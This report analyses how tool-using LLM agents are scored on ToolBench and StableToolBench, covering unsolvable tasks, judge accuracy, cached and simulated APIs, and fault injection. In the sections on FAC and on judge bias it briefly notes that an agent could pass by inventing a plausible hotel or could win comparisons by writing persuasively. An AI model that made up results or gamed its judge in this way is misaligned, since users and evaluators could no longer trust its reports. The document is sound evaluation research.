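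The remaining 16 passes would have to come from random decisions. In this run, the judge marked 16 tasks and 16 answers as unsure. If these 32 cases did not overlap with each other or with the unsolvable tasks, deciding them by coin toss would produce about 16 passes.

This breakdown is approximate because the calculation doesn't work for every run. In the first CoT run, subtracting the unsolvable tasks and the solved answers leaves 24 passes, but the judge gave only 20 "unsure" verdicts. ToolBench's judge votes several times on each run, and combining those votes may explain the mismatch.

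Whether a task is solvable depends on the request and the tools, which were the same in all six runs. The judge should therefore have called the same number of tasks unsolvable in each run, but the number ranged from 23 to 68. It averaged about 60 under DFS and 31 under CoT.

This accounts for most of the apparent benefit of searching. The average pass rate was 50.7% with DFS and 34.0% with CoT, a difference of 16.7 points. Extra unsolvable verdicts contributed 14.8 of those points, and extra solved answers contributed less than one point.

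Part of the large gain from DFS in ToolBench's original results may also have come from unsolvable tasks. The total pass rates don't show how much, so they are poor evidence of how much DFS helped. It probably did help, because it still scored higher in 2024 when a stronger judge evaluated a fixed set of tasks.

The win rates were no more reliable. The baseline for all six runs was the first CoT run, so its own 50% win rate comes from comparing it with itself. The second DFS run had a pass rate 13.5 points higher than the baseline's but won only 48% of its comparisons.

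### Fixing the set of tasks first

One way to avoid free passes is to remove the unsolvable tasks before testing. According to *EcoAct*, the AnyTool project did this by reviewing all of its tasks by hand. The pass rate is then the number of solved tasks divided by the number solved or unsolved. In the first DFS run above, 17 of the 184 answers with a clear verdict solved their task, or about 9%. This is only a rough correction because some of those answers belong to unsolvable tasks, but it is far below 50.5%.

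To filter the 1,100 ToolBench test tasks, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each judge every task by the same short set of rules. A task was unsolvable if it contained invalid information, such as a bad email address, or left out something essential, such as the restaurant's name in a request for directions. It was solvable if the available tools were enough to complete it.

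According to the StableToolBench paper, the benchmark accepts a task when "more than two" of the three models classify it as solvable, which literally means all three. But Guo and colleagues describe a majority vote on their project page and in the code repository, so two votes were probably enough.

The vote left 765 tasks:

| Type of task | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 600 | 474 | 21% |
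| Several tools | 500 | 291 | 42% |

The remaining set therefore has a larger share of single-tool tasks. It also leaves out requests that an agent should question or decline, so StableToolBench covers little of what relevance detection tests.

The filter also makes mistakes. When three people labelled 100 tasks, Gemini Pro agreed with them on 82%, GPT-4 Turbo on 80% and Claude 2 on 71%. GPT-3.5, the old judge, agreed on 65%. If the three voting models made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 87% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the models often misjudge the same tasks.

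Even so, using a fixed set of tasks is a clear improvement. Every agent now faces the same tasks, and an unsolvable task left in the set by mistake no longer passes automatically. Such a task lowers the highest score an honest agent can reach, but it does so for every agent.

The set of tasks can still change between papers. *CodeTool* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the model writes code to call its tools. Some requests failed because StableToolBench had no stored response for them, so the researchers removed tasks they couldn't reproduce. This left 580 of the 765 tasks, and the hardest of the six groups shrank from 61 to 17. An SoPR on the smaller set isn't directly comparable with one on the full set.

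### What earns half a point

With the tasks fixed, the judge only has to decide whether each answer is solved, unsolved or unsure. Guo and colleagues write that these verdicts "respectively contribute scores of 1, 0.5, and 0". Read literally, this gives an unsolved task half a point and an unsure one nothing.

The order of the words is almost certainly a mistake. The sensible reading is that a solved task earns 1, an unsure one 0.5 and an unsolved one 0:

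SoPR = (solved + 0.5 × unsure) / all tasks

Suppose the judge marks 50 of 100 answers as solved, 10 as unsure and 40 as unsolved. The SoPR is 55% under this formula but would be 70% under the literal reading.

The instructions in the code repository don't list the three values, but published results support the reading that unsolved answers earn nothing. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an SoPR of exactly 0 for one model on the group of 61 tasks in all three evaluations. If unsolved answers earned half a point, the judge would have had to be unsure about all 61 answers every time. It is much more likely that the model solved none of the tasks. Another entry in the same group is 3.3% with no variation between evaluations, which matches two solved tasks out of 61.

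Lu and colleagues repeat the same confusing order in *CodeTool*, although their version of the prompt makes the literal reading even stranger. They found the original judging unstable because models' answers resolve a request to different degrees, so they told the judge to mark partly solved answers as "unsure". Half a point for "unsure" then works as partial credit. Under the literal reading, an agent that found the cat facts and the news but no hotel would score less than one that found nothing.

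The overall SoPR is the unweighted average of the scores on six groups of tasks, so each task in the group of 61 counts about 2.7 times as much as a task in the group of 163. With scores near 50%, the choice of tasks alone gives the average a standard error of about 1.9 points.

Guo and colleagues report a smaller number after each score, usually about one point. They ran each agent once and had the judge evaluate its answers three times, so this number measures variation in the judge's verdicts, not in the agent's behavior. It would be small even if the judge made the same mistakes every time.

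### Solvable win rate and its baseline

SoWR compares each agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 running CoT. If only one of the two agents solved the task, that agent wins. Otherwise GPT-4 Turbo compares the runs and picks a winner. It does this three times, and the most frequent result counts.

ToolBench's win rate uses a similar procedure, and Qin and colleagues list the qualities that its judge looks for:

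- **Richness.** The answer contains the information the user needs.
- **Factuality.** The answer accurately describes what the agent did and what failed.
- **Reasoning.** If the task remains unsolved, the agent explains why.
- **Milestones.** The agent completed more of the intermediate steps.
- **Exploration.** The agent tried more of the potentially useful APIs.
- **Cost.** If both agents used the same number of APIs, the one with fewer repeated calls is better.

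Some of these preferences are debatable. An agent can win by trying more APIs, even when the user would prefer to get the same answer from fewer calls. Qin and colleagues found that human experts often disagreed about this, with some preferring a quick solution and others liking an agent to check its answer against several sources.

A win rate also means little without its baseline. *ToolGate* (2026), which proposes stricter checks on tool calls, compares its runs with those of Qwen-3 235B, a much larger and newer model than GPT-3.5. A 60% win rate against that baseline would be more impressive than 60% against GPT-3.5. StableToolBench's GPT-3.5 runs are public, so researchers can compare new agents with the same answers. But as agents improve, their win rates against this older baseline will bunch together near 100%.

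Ties can also change the score. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) counts a tie as half a win and lists the raw results. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, there were 223 wins, 458 losses and 84 ties, so the SoWR is 34.6%, but it would be 32.7% if ties were left out and 29.2% if they counted as losses. Ties hardly affect the score for ToolLLaMA-7B, which had only one.

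### When the two scores disagree

SoPR and SoWR can rank the same agents differently. These results come from the May 2024 evaluation by Guo and colleagues:

| Agent | SoPR | SoWR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 with CoT (baseline) | 46.6% | 50% by definition |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 with DFS | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with CoT | 53.1% | 71.3% |

GPT-3.5 with DFS solved more tasks according to the judge, but GPT-4 Turbo won more comparisons. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's wins must have come from pairs in which both agents solved the task or both failed, where the judge compares quality.

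A rough calculation that ignores "unsure" verdicts shows the size of this effect. If GPT-4 Turbo solved every task that the baseline solved, plus some others, it would win 6.5% of the pairs outright and need to win about 69% of the rest to reach an SoWR of 71.3%. If the two agents' successes were unrelated, it would need about 86%. Under the same two assumptions, GPT-3.5 with DFS would need 58% and 63%.

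GPT-4 Turbo may simply have written better answers. When both agents solve a task, a fuller report is useful to the user, and SoPR doesn't measure that. But a fuller explanation of a failure can also win a comparison, even though the user still doesn't have a hotel. SoPR is therefore the better guide to whether an agent gets tasks done, because SoWR also depends on how well the agent writes up the result.

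### How accurate was the judge?

Guo and colleagues had three people label 50 answers and 50 comparisons, and then measured how often each judge agreed with them.

| Judge | Answers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 78% |

GPT-3.5 did little better than random guessing at comparing runs, which helps explain the erratic win rates in the six-run experiment. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly better at this, but its lead on single answers was only three out of 50, which could easily be chance.

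The accuracy figures are also imprecise because there are so few examples. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 84% for the 74% figure and about 65% to 87% for the 78% figure.

Qin and colleagues had reported much better agreement for ToolBench's original ChatGPT judge, 87.1% on pass rate and 80.3% on win rate. They tested it on different runs, took the majority of at least four votes, and included unsolvable tasks, some of which may have been easy to judge. The two studies don't contradict each other, but the higher figures don't apply to every set of tasks.

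### How judging errors shrink a difference

A judge's mistakes make good and bad agents look more alike. Suppose an agent truly solves a share p of its tasks, and the judge is right with probability a whether the answer is correct or not. The judge passes a·p correct answers and wrongly passes (1 − a)(1 − p) incorrect ones, so the expected score is:

observed score = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·p

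When one agent's score is subtracted from another's, the constant 1 − a cancels:

observed difference = (2a − 1) × true difference

For a = 0.74, the factor is 0.48. If one agent truly solves 70% of tasks and another solves 50%, their expected scores are 59.6% and 50.0%, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 9.6 points. If the judge guesses at random, a = 0.5 and the expected difference is zero.

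The judge's accuracy is too uncertain to correct the published scores by reversing the formula. Doing so would turn the 16.4-point gap between GPT-3.5 with DFS and with CoT into a gap of about 34 points. But the factor ranges from 0.21 to 0.68 across the confidence interval, so the true gap could be anything from about 24 to 78 points.

The assumption that the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers may also be false. With a = 0.74, an agent that solved nothing would score 26% on average. GPT-4o, which Guo and colleagues later used as the judge, gave several agents scores below 10%, so it can't have passed 26% of their wrong answers.

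More generally, if the judge passes a share s of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones, the measured difference between two agents' pass rates is the true difference multiplied by s − f. Two judges with the same overall accuracy can therefore produce quite different scores. A benchmark would need to report s and f separately for readers to correct its scores, and 50 labelled answers are too few to estimate both well.

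These formulas also assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Suppose two agents each solve half their tasks, and the judge passes 80% of the correct answers from both. If one agent writes more persuasively, the judge might pass 30% of its wrong answers but only 15% of the other's. The persuasive agent would then score 55% and the other 47.5%, though they are equally good. Testing more tasks wouldn't remove this gap, because it comes from the judge and not from chance.

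### Same runs, different judge

StableToolBench's two sets of scores are a useful test of how much the judge matters. The agents ran in February 2024, and the model `gpt-4-turbo-preview` judged their answers. Guo and colleagues then found that this judge could be unstable, and in May they re-evaluated the February runs with a fixed version, `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09`.

| Agent | SoPR, February | SoPR, May | Change |
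|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-0613, CoT | 49.1% | 46.6% | −2.5 |
| GPT-3.5-0613, DFS | 68.1% | 63.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-3.5-1106, CoT | 52.1% | 48.8% | −3.3 |
| GPT-3.5-1106, DFS | 69.9% | 62.2% | −7.7 |
| GPT-4-0613, CoT | 55.4% | 48.2% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4-0613, DFS | 69.7% | 58.5% | −11.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CoT | 60.8% | 53.1% | −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFS | 73.2% | 60.6% | −12.6 |
| ToolLLaMA v2, CoT | 38.9% | 33.9% | −5.0 |
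| ToolLLaMA v2, DFS | 58.7% | 46.6% | −12.1 |

ToolLLaMA is an open model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench data.

Every score fell, three of them by more than 11 points. The agents' answers appear to have been the same, so the change of judge is the most likely explanation. The variations reported with the February scores were small, mostly around one point, and gave no indication that a different version of the same judge would change the scores so much.

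With the new judge, the scores of the GPT-4 agents fell by 9.7 points on average, about twice as much as those of the GPT-3.5 agents. GPT-4 Turbo with DFS had the highest score in February, but in May both GPT-3.5 agents with DFS were ahead of it by less than three points.

This undermines the benchmark's finding that GPT-4 models generally outperform GPT-3.5 models. Guo and colleagues kept that claim in the version of the paper with the May scores, but those scores support it only for the CoT runs, not the DFS runs. DFS still beat CoT for all five models under both judges, by an average of 16.7 points in February and 12.1 in May.

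Win rates changed less, by at most 7.5 points. SoWR compares two agents' answers, so a judge that becomes stricter with both may barely change the result.

It isn't clear which judge was more accurate. The human check that produced the 74% figure used the preview model, and its sample of 50 answers was too small to settle the question. The repository's example commands still use the preview model, so anyone who copies them may get scores that don't match the May results.

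Scores also changed for reasons other than the judge. In September 2024, the maintainers found problems in the code that ran ToolLLaMA and updated its results. Its CoT score rose from 33.9% to 48.2%, level with GPT-4-0613, and its DFS score rose from 46.6% to 54.6%. The updated list also gives ToolLLaMA with DFS an average SoWR of 54.0%, which is an arithmetic error because its six group scores average 46.1%.

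### Judging only the final answer

Guo and colleagues introduced another score, Final Answer Completeness (FAC), in a 2025 paper. The judge sees only the user's request and the agent's final answer, and marks the answer as solved or unsolved. They reasoned that users need an answer and mostly don't care how the agent found it.

To avoid depending on a commercial model that can change, they trained their own judge:

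1. They took 3,714 examples from ToolBench's training data.
2. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer as solved or unsolved.
3. Two people labelled 77 of the examples as a check.
4. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the models' labels, with a tag for the model that had produced each one.
5. When scoring, they use the GPT-4 Turbo tag, because that model had agreed best with the people.

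The trained judge agreed with each person on 88.3% of the examples, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.2%. These results are encouraging, but with only 77 examples, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be between 79% and 94%. If its errors were symmetric, a judge with 88.3% accuracy would shrink a true difference to 0.77 of its size, compared with the 0.48 calculated above.

FAC measures whether an answer addresses every part of the request, not whether the answer is true. Its instructions tell the judge to assume that the information is accurate unless there is a severe factual error. Suppose the agent planning the cat's party finds the facts and the news, but the hotel search fails. If the agent admits this, its answer is unsolved because one part is missing, but if it makes up a plausible hotel, the answer may count as solved.

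The repository calls the same score "Final-Answer-Correctness", which is misleading. Completeness is the more accurate name.

FAC leaves out truth for a practical reason. StableToolBench simulates many of its APIs, so the information an agent receives may be invented, and the judge can't look it up. The judge could still check whether the agent's answer matches what the tools returned if it had the record of the run, but FAC uses only the final answer.

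The same paper reports both scores for three models, with GPT-4o judging SoPR. The SoPR averages here are recalculated from the six group scores because most of the published averages don't match them.

| Agent | SoPR | FAC |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA v2, CoT | 23.6% | 37.9% |
| ToolLLaMA v2, DFS | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, CoT | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, DFS | 28.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, CoT | 32.0% | 44.3% |
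| GPT-4o, DFS | 32.3% | 45.3% |

FAC is 12 to 14 points higher than SoPR for every agent, and both scores rank the three models in the same order. The FAC judge is deliberately lenient, with instructions not to be "too harsh", so the gap doesn't mean that SoPR missed that many good answers. Some of the gap could also come from invented answers, which can't be identified from the two totals.

The SoPR scores are much lower than those from 2024. GPT-4o with CoT scores 32.0%, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.1%. Both the judge and the simulated APIs had changed, so the lower score doesn't mean that the newer model is worse.

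GPT-4o seems to have been a strict judge. When Guo and colleagues used it on ToolBench's old runs, GPT-4 with DFS scored 18.5% and ToolLLaMA with DFS scored 8.2%. They attribute the low scores mainly to the stricter judge, but those runs also contained many failed API calls. An SoPR should therefore be reported with both the name of the judge and the version of the benchmark.

### Newer judges and narrower questions

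*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* reran several models on ToolBench in 2024 and found that their absolute pass rates already depended heavily on which version of GPT judged them. The paper's method still beat the models it was compared with, so a comparison can hold under a different judge even when the scores change, though StableToolBench's May results show that it doesn't always.

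LLM judges remain common in newer benchmarks. MCP-AgentBench, by Guo, Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind StableToolBench), uses one to evaluate agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard. *ToolGate* also relies on LLM judges for its ToolBench results. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo was in early 2024, so the 74% figure is probably too low for them. But a stronger judge must still be checked against human verdicts, and its scores can't simply be added to a table of scores from an older judge.

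The kind of question matters as well as the model. A narrow question, such as whether two parameter values match (used in PluginEval), leaves less room for interpretation than whether a long answer solves a multi-part task.

The cat's party could be scored this way. Fixed rules could check that the agent called the hotel API for Houston, and a judge could then decide only whether the API returned the hotel in the answer. This would catch an invented hotel, which FAC might pass. But somebody has to write the checks for each task, and the checks could reject a good solution that nobody expected.

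## What do cached and simulated APIs do to the results?

When Guo and colleagues tested ToolBench's real APIs for StableToolBench, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Their benchmark therefore puts a virtual server between the agent and the APIs, with stored responses and a language model (the API simulator) that generates missing ones. This makes scores easier to repeat, but they also depend on information that may be false.

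### Broken APIs and falling scores

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the calls for this check, and the researchers used keywords in the responses to sort the calls into successes, unavailable APIs and failed authorisation. Some calls failed because the local copy of the documentation contained errors, which the researchers later fixed, and not because a service had closed. Others may have failed because services refused the shared key that ToolBench gives its users.

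To see how broken APIs affect scores, Guo and colleagues disabled 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked. A call to a disabled tool returned a message saying that the API hadn't provided any useful information. On one group of 163 tasks, the solvable pass rate (SoPR) fell considerably as they disabled more tools.

When API services shut down, it's hard to compare models tested at different times. If a hotel service closes in June, an agent tested in September can't finish a request for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston, so it will look worse than an equally good agent tested in March.

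### The virtual server, step by step

The server handles every call in the same order:

1. It looks in its cache, the store of earlier responses, for the same API and the same arguments. If it finds them, it returns the stored response.
2. Otherwise, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, it sends the call to the simulator.
4. It stores the new response, real or simulated, in the cache.

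The original simulator was GPT-4 Turbo. For each call, it received the API's documentation and up to five stored calls to the same API as examples.

Step 4 makes an invented response permanent. Suppose the hotel service is down when the first agent searches for rooms in downtown Houston, and the simulator makes up a hotel at $129 a night. Every later agent that makes the same search gets the same invented hotel, even after the real service recovers, because the server finds the stored response at step 1 and never tries the service again. The invented hotel could also become an example for later simulated searches. Guo and colleagues describe the examples as real calls, but the cache that supplies them holds both real and simulated responses, so the server would need a record of which ones are real.

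A comparison between agents can still be fair despite the imaginary hotel, since all agents that make this search get the same response. The hotel is a bigger problem for predicting how an agent would do with real tools, because an agent can pass by recommending a place that doesn't exist.

A small change to step 4 would keep real and simulated responses apart. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan trips for groups, also uses a language model to answer calls that aren't in its cache. But it saves these answers in a separate file, so the main cache contains only real responses, and researchers can later repeat the missed calls with the real tools. *ParaAgent* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, adds simulated responses to the cache to save money. That is easier to justify in training, because researchers can still test the finished agent on real tools.

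### How stable the scores became

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the virtual server in place, and calls to disabled tools went straight to the simulator. Even with half of the tools disabled, the average SoPR over all six groups of tasks stayed within its usual variation.

The simulator is a commercial model that can change, so StableToolBench also tests two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each at two levels of randomness. Each agent's highest and lowest scores across these four settings differed by 1.3 to 4.1 points. The GPT-4 Turbo agent using DFS had the largest range, from 73.2% to 77.3%. StableToolBench describes these differences as acceptable. Each agent ran only once per setting, so some of the variation probably came from the agents. Still, a gap of three or four points between agents tested with different simulators is weak evidence that one is better.

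The cache provides most of the stability. In February 2024 it held 164,980 responses, 83% from the researchers' new experiments and the rest from ToolBench's training and test data. The researchers measured the hit rate (the share of calls the cache could answer) for eight agents and three versions of the cache. The middle version had 91.6% of the final entries.

| Agents | ToolBench data only | Middle version | Final version |
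|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-0613 and GPT-4-0613, CoT and DFS | 12% | 35–36% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 and GPT-4 Turbo, CoT | 12% | 35% | 88–91% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 and GPT-4 Turbo, DFS | 11–12% | 35% | 76–78% |

The first 123,000 or so new entries raised the hit rate from about 12% to 35%, and the last 14,000 raised it to between 76% and 97%. The researchers measured the hit rates only a day after they stopped adding to the cache, so the last entries probably included calls from earlier runs of these same agents. An agent that repeated its recent calls would find most of them in the cache.

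### Calls that nobody has recorded

Guo and colleagues treat GPT-3.5-1106 and GPT-4 Turbo as agents whose calls were not used to build the cache, and take their final hit rates as a sign that the cache will also help with new methods. But with the middle version of the cache, these two agents had almost the same hit rates as the agents whose calls were supposedly included. Their hit rates rose above 35% only after the last entries were added, which suggests that the final cache contained their calls too. A new agent's hit rate could therefore be much closer to 35% than to 76%. The paper acknowledges that the cache may be less effective for future methods.

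Even with a high hit rate, many runs include at least one call that isn't cached. If a run makes five calls and each is independently as likely to be cached as the others, all five are cached in 86% of runs at a hit rate of 97%, 25% at a hit rate of 76%, and about 0.5% at a hit rate of 35%.

Most of a new agent's responses would then come from outside the cache. Suppose 35% of its calls are in the cache, and the real APIs answer 44.4% of the rest, as in the first check. About 29% of its calls would get a live response and 36% a simulated one. Once the server had stored these responses, a second run that made the same calls would get the same responses and look stable.

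An older agent and a new one can therefore face different environments in the same benchmark. The older agent mostly gets stored responses, including some errors that the researchers kept for realism. The new agent gets a simulated response wherever the cache and the real API both fail. Simulation could help the new agent by supplying information where the real service would return an error, or hurt it by giving less useful responses than the real service would. Publishing each agent's share of stored, live and simulated responses would at least show how different their environments were.

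Another option is to return an error when no suitable response is on record. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains and tests agents this way on 993 tools, using real responses recorded beforehand. The simulator first looks for an identical call. If there isn't one, a language model compares the call with similar recorded ones. It can return a recorded response if the two calls mean the same thing, such as searches for "hotel" and "hotels", write a new response if they differ in a minor detail, or reject the call.

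Over 124,765 calls by a small model at different stages of training, the results were:

| What the simulator did | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Returned the response to an identical call | 33.1% |
| Returned the response to an equivalent call | 18.4% |
| Wrote a new response based on similar calls | 13.8% |
| Returned an error | 34.7% |

The exact-match rate is close to the 35% for StableToolBench's middle cache, although the tools and agents differed. Accepting equivalent calls raised the share of recorded responses to just over half. Of the responses that weren't errors, 79% were exact copies of real ones.

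The simulator may reject a valid call because no one has made it before. One task in the dataset is to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and the recorded solution uses the same tool to look up both domains. An agent that found the dates with another tool might get an error, even though its method would have worked.

Lu and colleagues argue that the simulator rarely rejects valid calls. In successful runs, about 24% of calls differed from the recorded solution, so the simulator accepts some alternatives. In failed runs, 67% of calls differed in major ways from anything on record, which they take as a sign that the simulator mostly returned errors for bad calls. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run can also fail when the simulator rejects a valid call. Replaying a sample of the rejected calls on the real tools would show how many were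 invalid.

### Plausible responses and accurate ones

A benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still give wrong responses. Guo and colleagues tested the realism of their first simulator by showing three annotators pairs of real and simulated responses for 70 working APIs. The annotators judged which response seemed more real overall, which followed the documented format better and which better fulfilled the request. They often rated the two equally, and otherwise tended to favour the simulated response.

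The annotators worked from descriptions of the APIs, and the simulator generated its responses from the same documentation. Real services often depart from their documentation, so annotators can prefer a simulated response that is tidier than the real one.

One person also checked 50 simulated responses against the documentation and found 45 reasonable, three unreasonable and two uncertain. With only 50 examples, the true share of reasonable responses could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If 6% of simulated responses are unreasonable, as in this sample, a run with five of them has about a 27% chance of including at least one unreasonable response, assuming the errors are independent.

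Neither check required the simulated response to contain the same facts as the real one. Guo and colleagues considered that unnecessary because a simulated weather service only needs to return a reasonable temperature. This works for testing whether an agent can call the service and read the number, but it works less well when an agent combines several sources. For example, a simulated hotel search might return an address in downtown Houston that a real map service can't find. An agent that checks the address would then have more trouble than one that doesn't.

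### MirrorAPI

For their 2025 simulator, MirrorAPI, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the behaviour of real APIs. They collected the training data as follows:

1. Language models imagined situations in which someone might use an API, then wrote calls to suit them.
2. The researchers sent 200 calls to each available API and recorded the responses.
3. They removed most failed calls, but kept about 10,000 in which the caller had made a mistake, such as leaving out a required parameter.
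4. GPT-4o removed responses that didn't fit the API's documentation.
5. GPT-4o wrote more calls and responses based on the real ones, mainly to help with APIs that had few examples.

The training set had 95,272 examples from 7,437 APIs. For another 44,440 training examples, OpenAI's o1-preview added an explanation of how the API might have produced its response.

Two scores measure how closely the simulated responses match real ones. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two texts share, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. Both scores have a maximum of 100 here.

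| Calls tested | GPT-4o, BLEU | MirrorAPI, BLEU | GPT-4o, cosine | MirrorAPI, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, API in training data with many examples | 10.0 | 74.2 | 55.8 | 88.7 |
| Successful, API in training data with few examples | 14.8 | 86.3 | 52.8 | 94.2 |
| Successful, new API | 13.4 | 35.6 | 63.1 | 69.9 |
| Failed, new API | 10.7 | 89.9 | 36.0 | 94.1 |

MirrorAPI's responses are much closer to the real ones for APIs it trained on. With new APIs, it reproduces error messages very well, probably because many services word them alike, but its advantage on successful calls is much smaller. Neither scale directly tests whether the facts are correct. Two hotel listings with identical fields and different prices would share most of their words, so a simulated listing can score high even if it gives the user the wrong price.

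A more useful test is whether agents get the same scores with simulated tools as with real ones. Guo and colleagues couldn't use StableToolBench's own tasks for this because many of the APIs no longer worked. They had GPT-4o write new requests for APIs that still worked, removed the unsolvable requests, and ran agents on the rest with the real tools. They then removed every request that had involved an unavailable tool, which left 158 requests.

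Three models attempted these requests using both CoT and DFS, with the real APIs, MirrorAPI or GPT-4o answering their calls. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, but scores with GPT-4o were much lower. The close match is better evidence for MirrorAPI than any similarity score. The lower scores with GPT-4o are a reason to be cautious about the earlier human comparison, since responses that look convincing may still make tasks harder to complete.

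The test used only 158 requests, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points. An agent can also get the same total score in two environments while succeeding on different requests in each. And because the test excluded requests with unavailable tools, it shows only that MirrorAPI can stand in for services that work, which is easier than imitating services that sometimes fail.

MirrorAPI-Cache is a version of the general model made for StableToolBench and trained further on 110,700 examples, mostly to match the benchmark's cache. On 200 held-out stored responses, its BLEU score was 84.9, against 27.1 for the general model. The paper describes the stored responses as real, but the original server also stored simulated ones. If any of those remained in the training data, MirrorAPI-Cache learned to imitate responses made up by GPT-4 Turbo as well as real ones.

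### Newer comparisons with real tools

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, compared two simulators with the real tools of Lark, a workplace app for messages, calendars and documents. One simulator worked only from the documentation. The other was a Python program written by a language model that had seen many real calls and responses, including deliberately faulty ones. The comparison used 50 real calls, half of which had succeeded, and each simulator was given the data Lark had held at the time of each call.

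| Simulator | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Agreement with Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Built from real calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

Since half the calls were valid, guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the documentation-only simulator was barely useful. It rejected 13 valid calls, often because of rules it had made up, which would lower a good agent's score. It also accepted eight invalid calls, which would raise a careless agent's score. If GPT-4o made similar mistakes in the 158-request test, that could help explain why agents did so badly with it. These 50 calls cover only one app, but the gap between the two simulators is too large to be due to chance.

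How accurately a model simulates a tool depends more on the kind of tool than on which of the best models is used. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team asked models to predict what a real environment had returned, and an LLM judge compared each prediction with the recorded response. The best score was 70 out of 100 for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but 38 for web search. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities the judge assessed. Three judges ranked the models almost identically but gave different absolute scores, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of responses were right.

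The low search score makes sense because a model simulating a search tool can learn what a results page looks like but has no access to what the web contained on the day of the search. Search results for BFCL's web questions would be especially hard to simulate because the evaluator checks for one particular fact.

The team also trained agents on simulated MCP tools and then tested them on real ones. Training with an ordinary simulation lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5% and raised it on another from 21.5% to 24.6%. The scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8% when the simulator also received a description of the hidden data and instructions about how to respond. Those instructions included deliberate faults, so the gain didn't come only from making the simulation more accurate.

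*GTM* (2025) reports more favorable results for a simulator trained on more than 20,000 tools, with response quality comparable to that of actual tools. That may be true of format and internal consistency, which were among its training goals. But the results from Lark and web search suggest that it may not be true of a tool's hidden rules or current facts.

### Why depth-first search lost its advantage

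Changing the API environment can change which method looks better. In 2024, ToolLLaMA scored far higher with depth-first search than with chain-of-thought, but the difference disappeared with MirrorAPI-Cache.

| ToolLLaMA results | CoT | DFS | Gain from DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 33.9% | 46.6% | 12.7 points |
| September 2024, after a code correction | 48.2% | 54.6% | 6.4 points |
| 2025, with MirrorAPI-Cache | 22.8% | 22.9% | 0.1 points |

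The last row uses the published averages. Recalculating them from the six groups of tasks gives a gain of 0.4 points, which is still negligible. The correction in September 2024 halved the original gain of 12.7 points, so the environment can't have caused the whole drop.

Guo and colleagues think the gain shrank because fewer API calls failed, which left DFS with less to retry. As a simplified example, suppose a task needs five calls, each with a 10% chance of failing, and one failure ruins a CoT run. CoT then succeeds 59% of the time. If DFS can replace each failed call with one attempt at an equally reliable alternative, it succeeds 95% of the time. When no calls fail, both methods always succeed and the 36-point gap disappears. Real CoT agents can recover from some errors, so the actual gap would be smaller.

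The judge had also changed, from GPT-4 Turbo to the stricter GPT-4o. A strict judge can shrink the difference between two methods by failing many of the extra solutions that the better method finds. But the new judge still scored GPT-4o about eight points above ToolLLaMA, so it could distinguish some agents. In the new environment, DFS also improved Final Answer Completeness, which has its own judge, by at most 1.2 points for any of the three models.

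These results make the researchers' explanation more likely, but they don't isolate the cause. Doing so would require testing the same agents with the same judge in two versions of the environment, one with failing calls and one without. The 158-request test doesn't provide this comparison because the researchers had removed the requests with broken tools.

The 2025 scores are a poor reason to give up on DFS. Its extra search might help developers a lot if they depend on unreliable services, though it may be unnecessary if their tools rarely fail.

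### Outages and other missing failures

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't imitate connection problems, though they say testers could add them. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) did this in its own environment by rejecting calls at random. Rejecting 10% of calls noticeably lowered scores at every difficulty level, and rejecting 30% lowered them further. *ParaAgent* builds such faults into its simulator, which sometimes returns a network failure or a message that the agent has made too many requests.

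Random rejections are easy to control, but real outages tend to come in clusters. Retrying a call after a random fault will probably work, but retrying straight away won't help if a hotel service is down for an hour. A benchmark with only random faults could therefore favour agents that keep repeating the same call over agents that look for another service.

Some failures don't produce an error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded the responses of real tools and then reran agents with one of 12 kinds of fault added. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 tests, and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they had usually accepted a wrong response and continued confidently.

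How well the weakest agent recovered depended on the kind of failure. A rule to retry failed calls raised its success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, it succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy the researchers tried. Out-of-date data is harder to notice than a timeout, because a week-old hotel price looks just like a current one.

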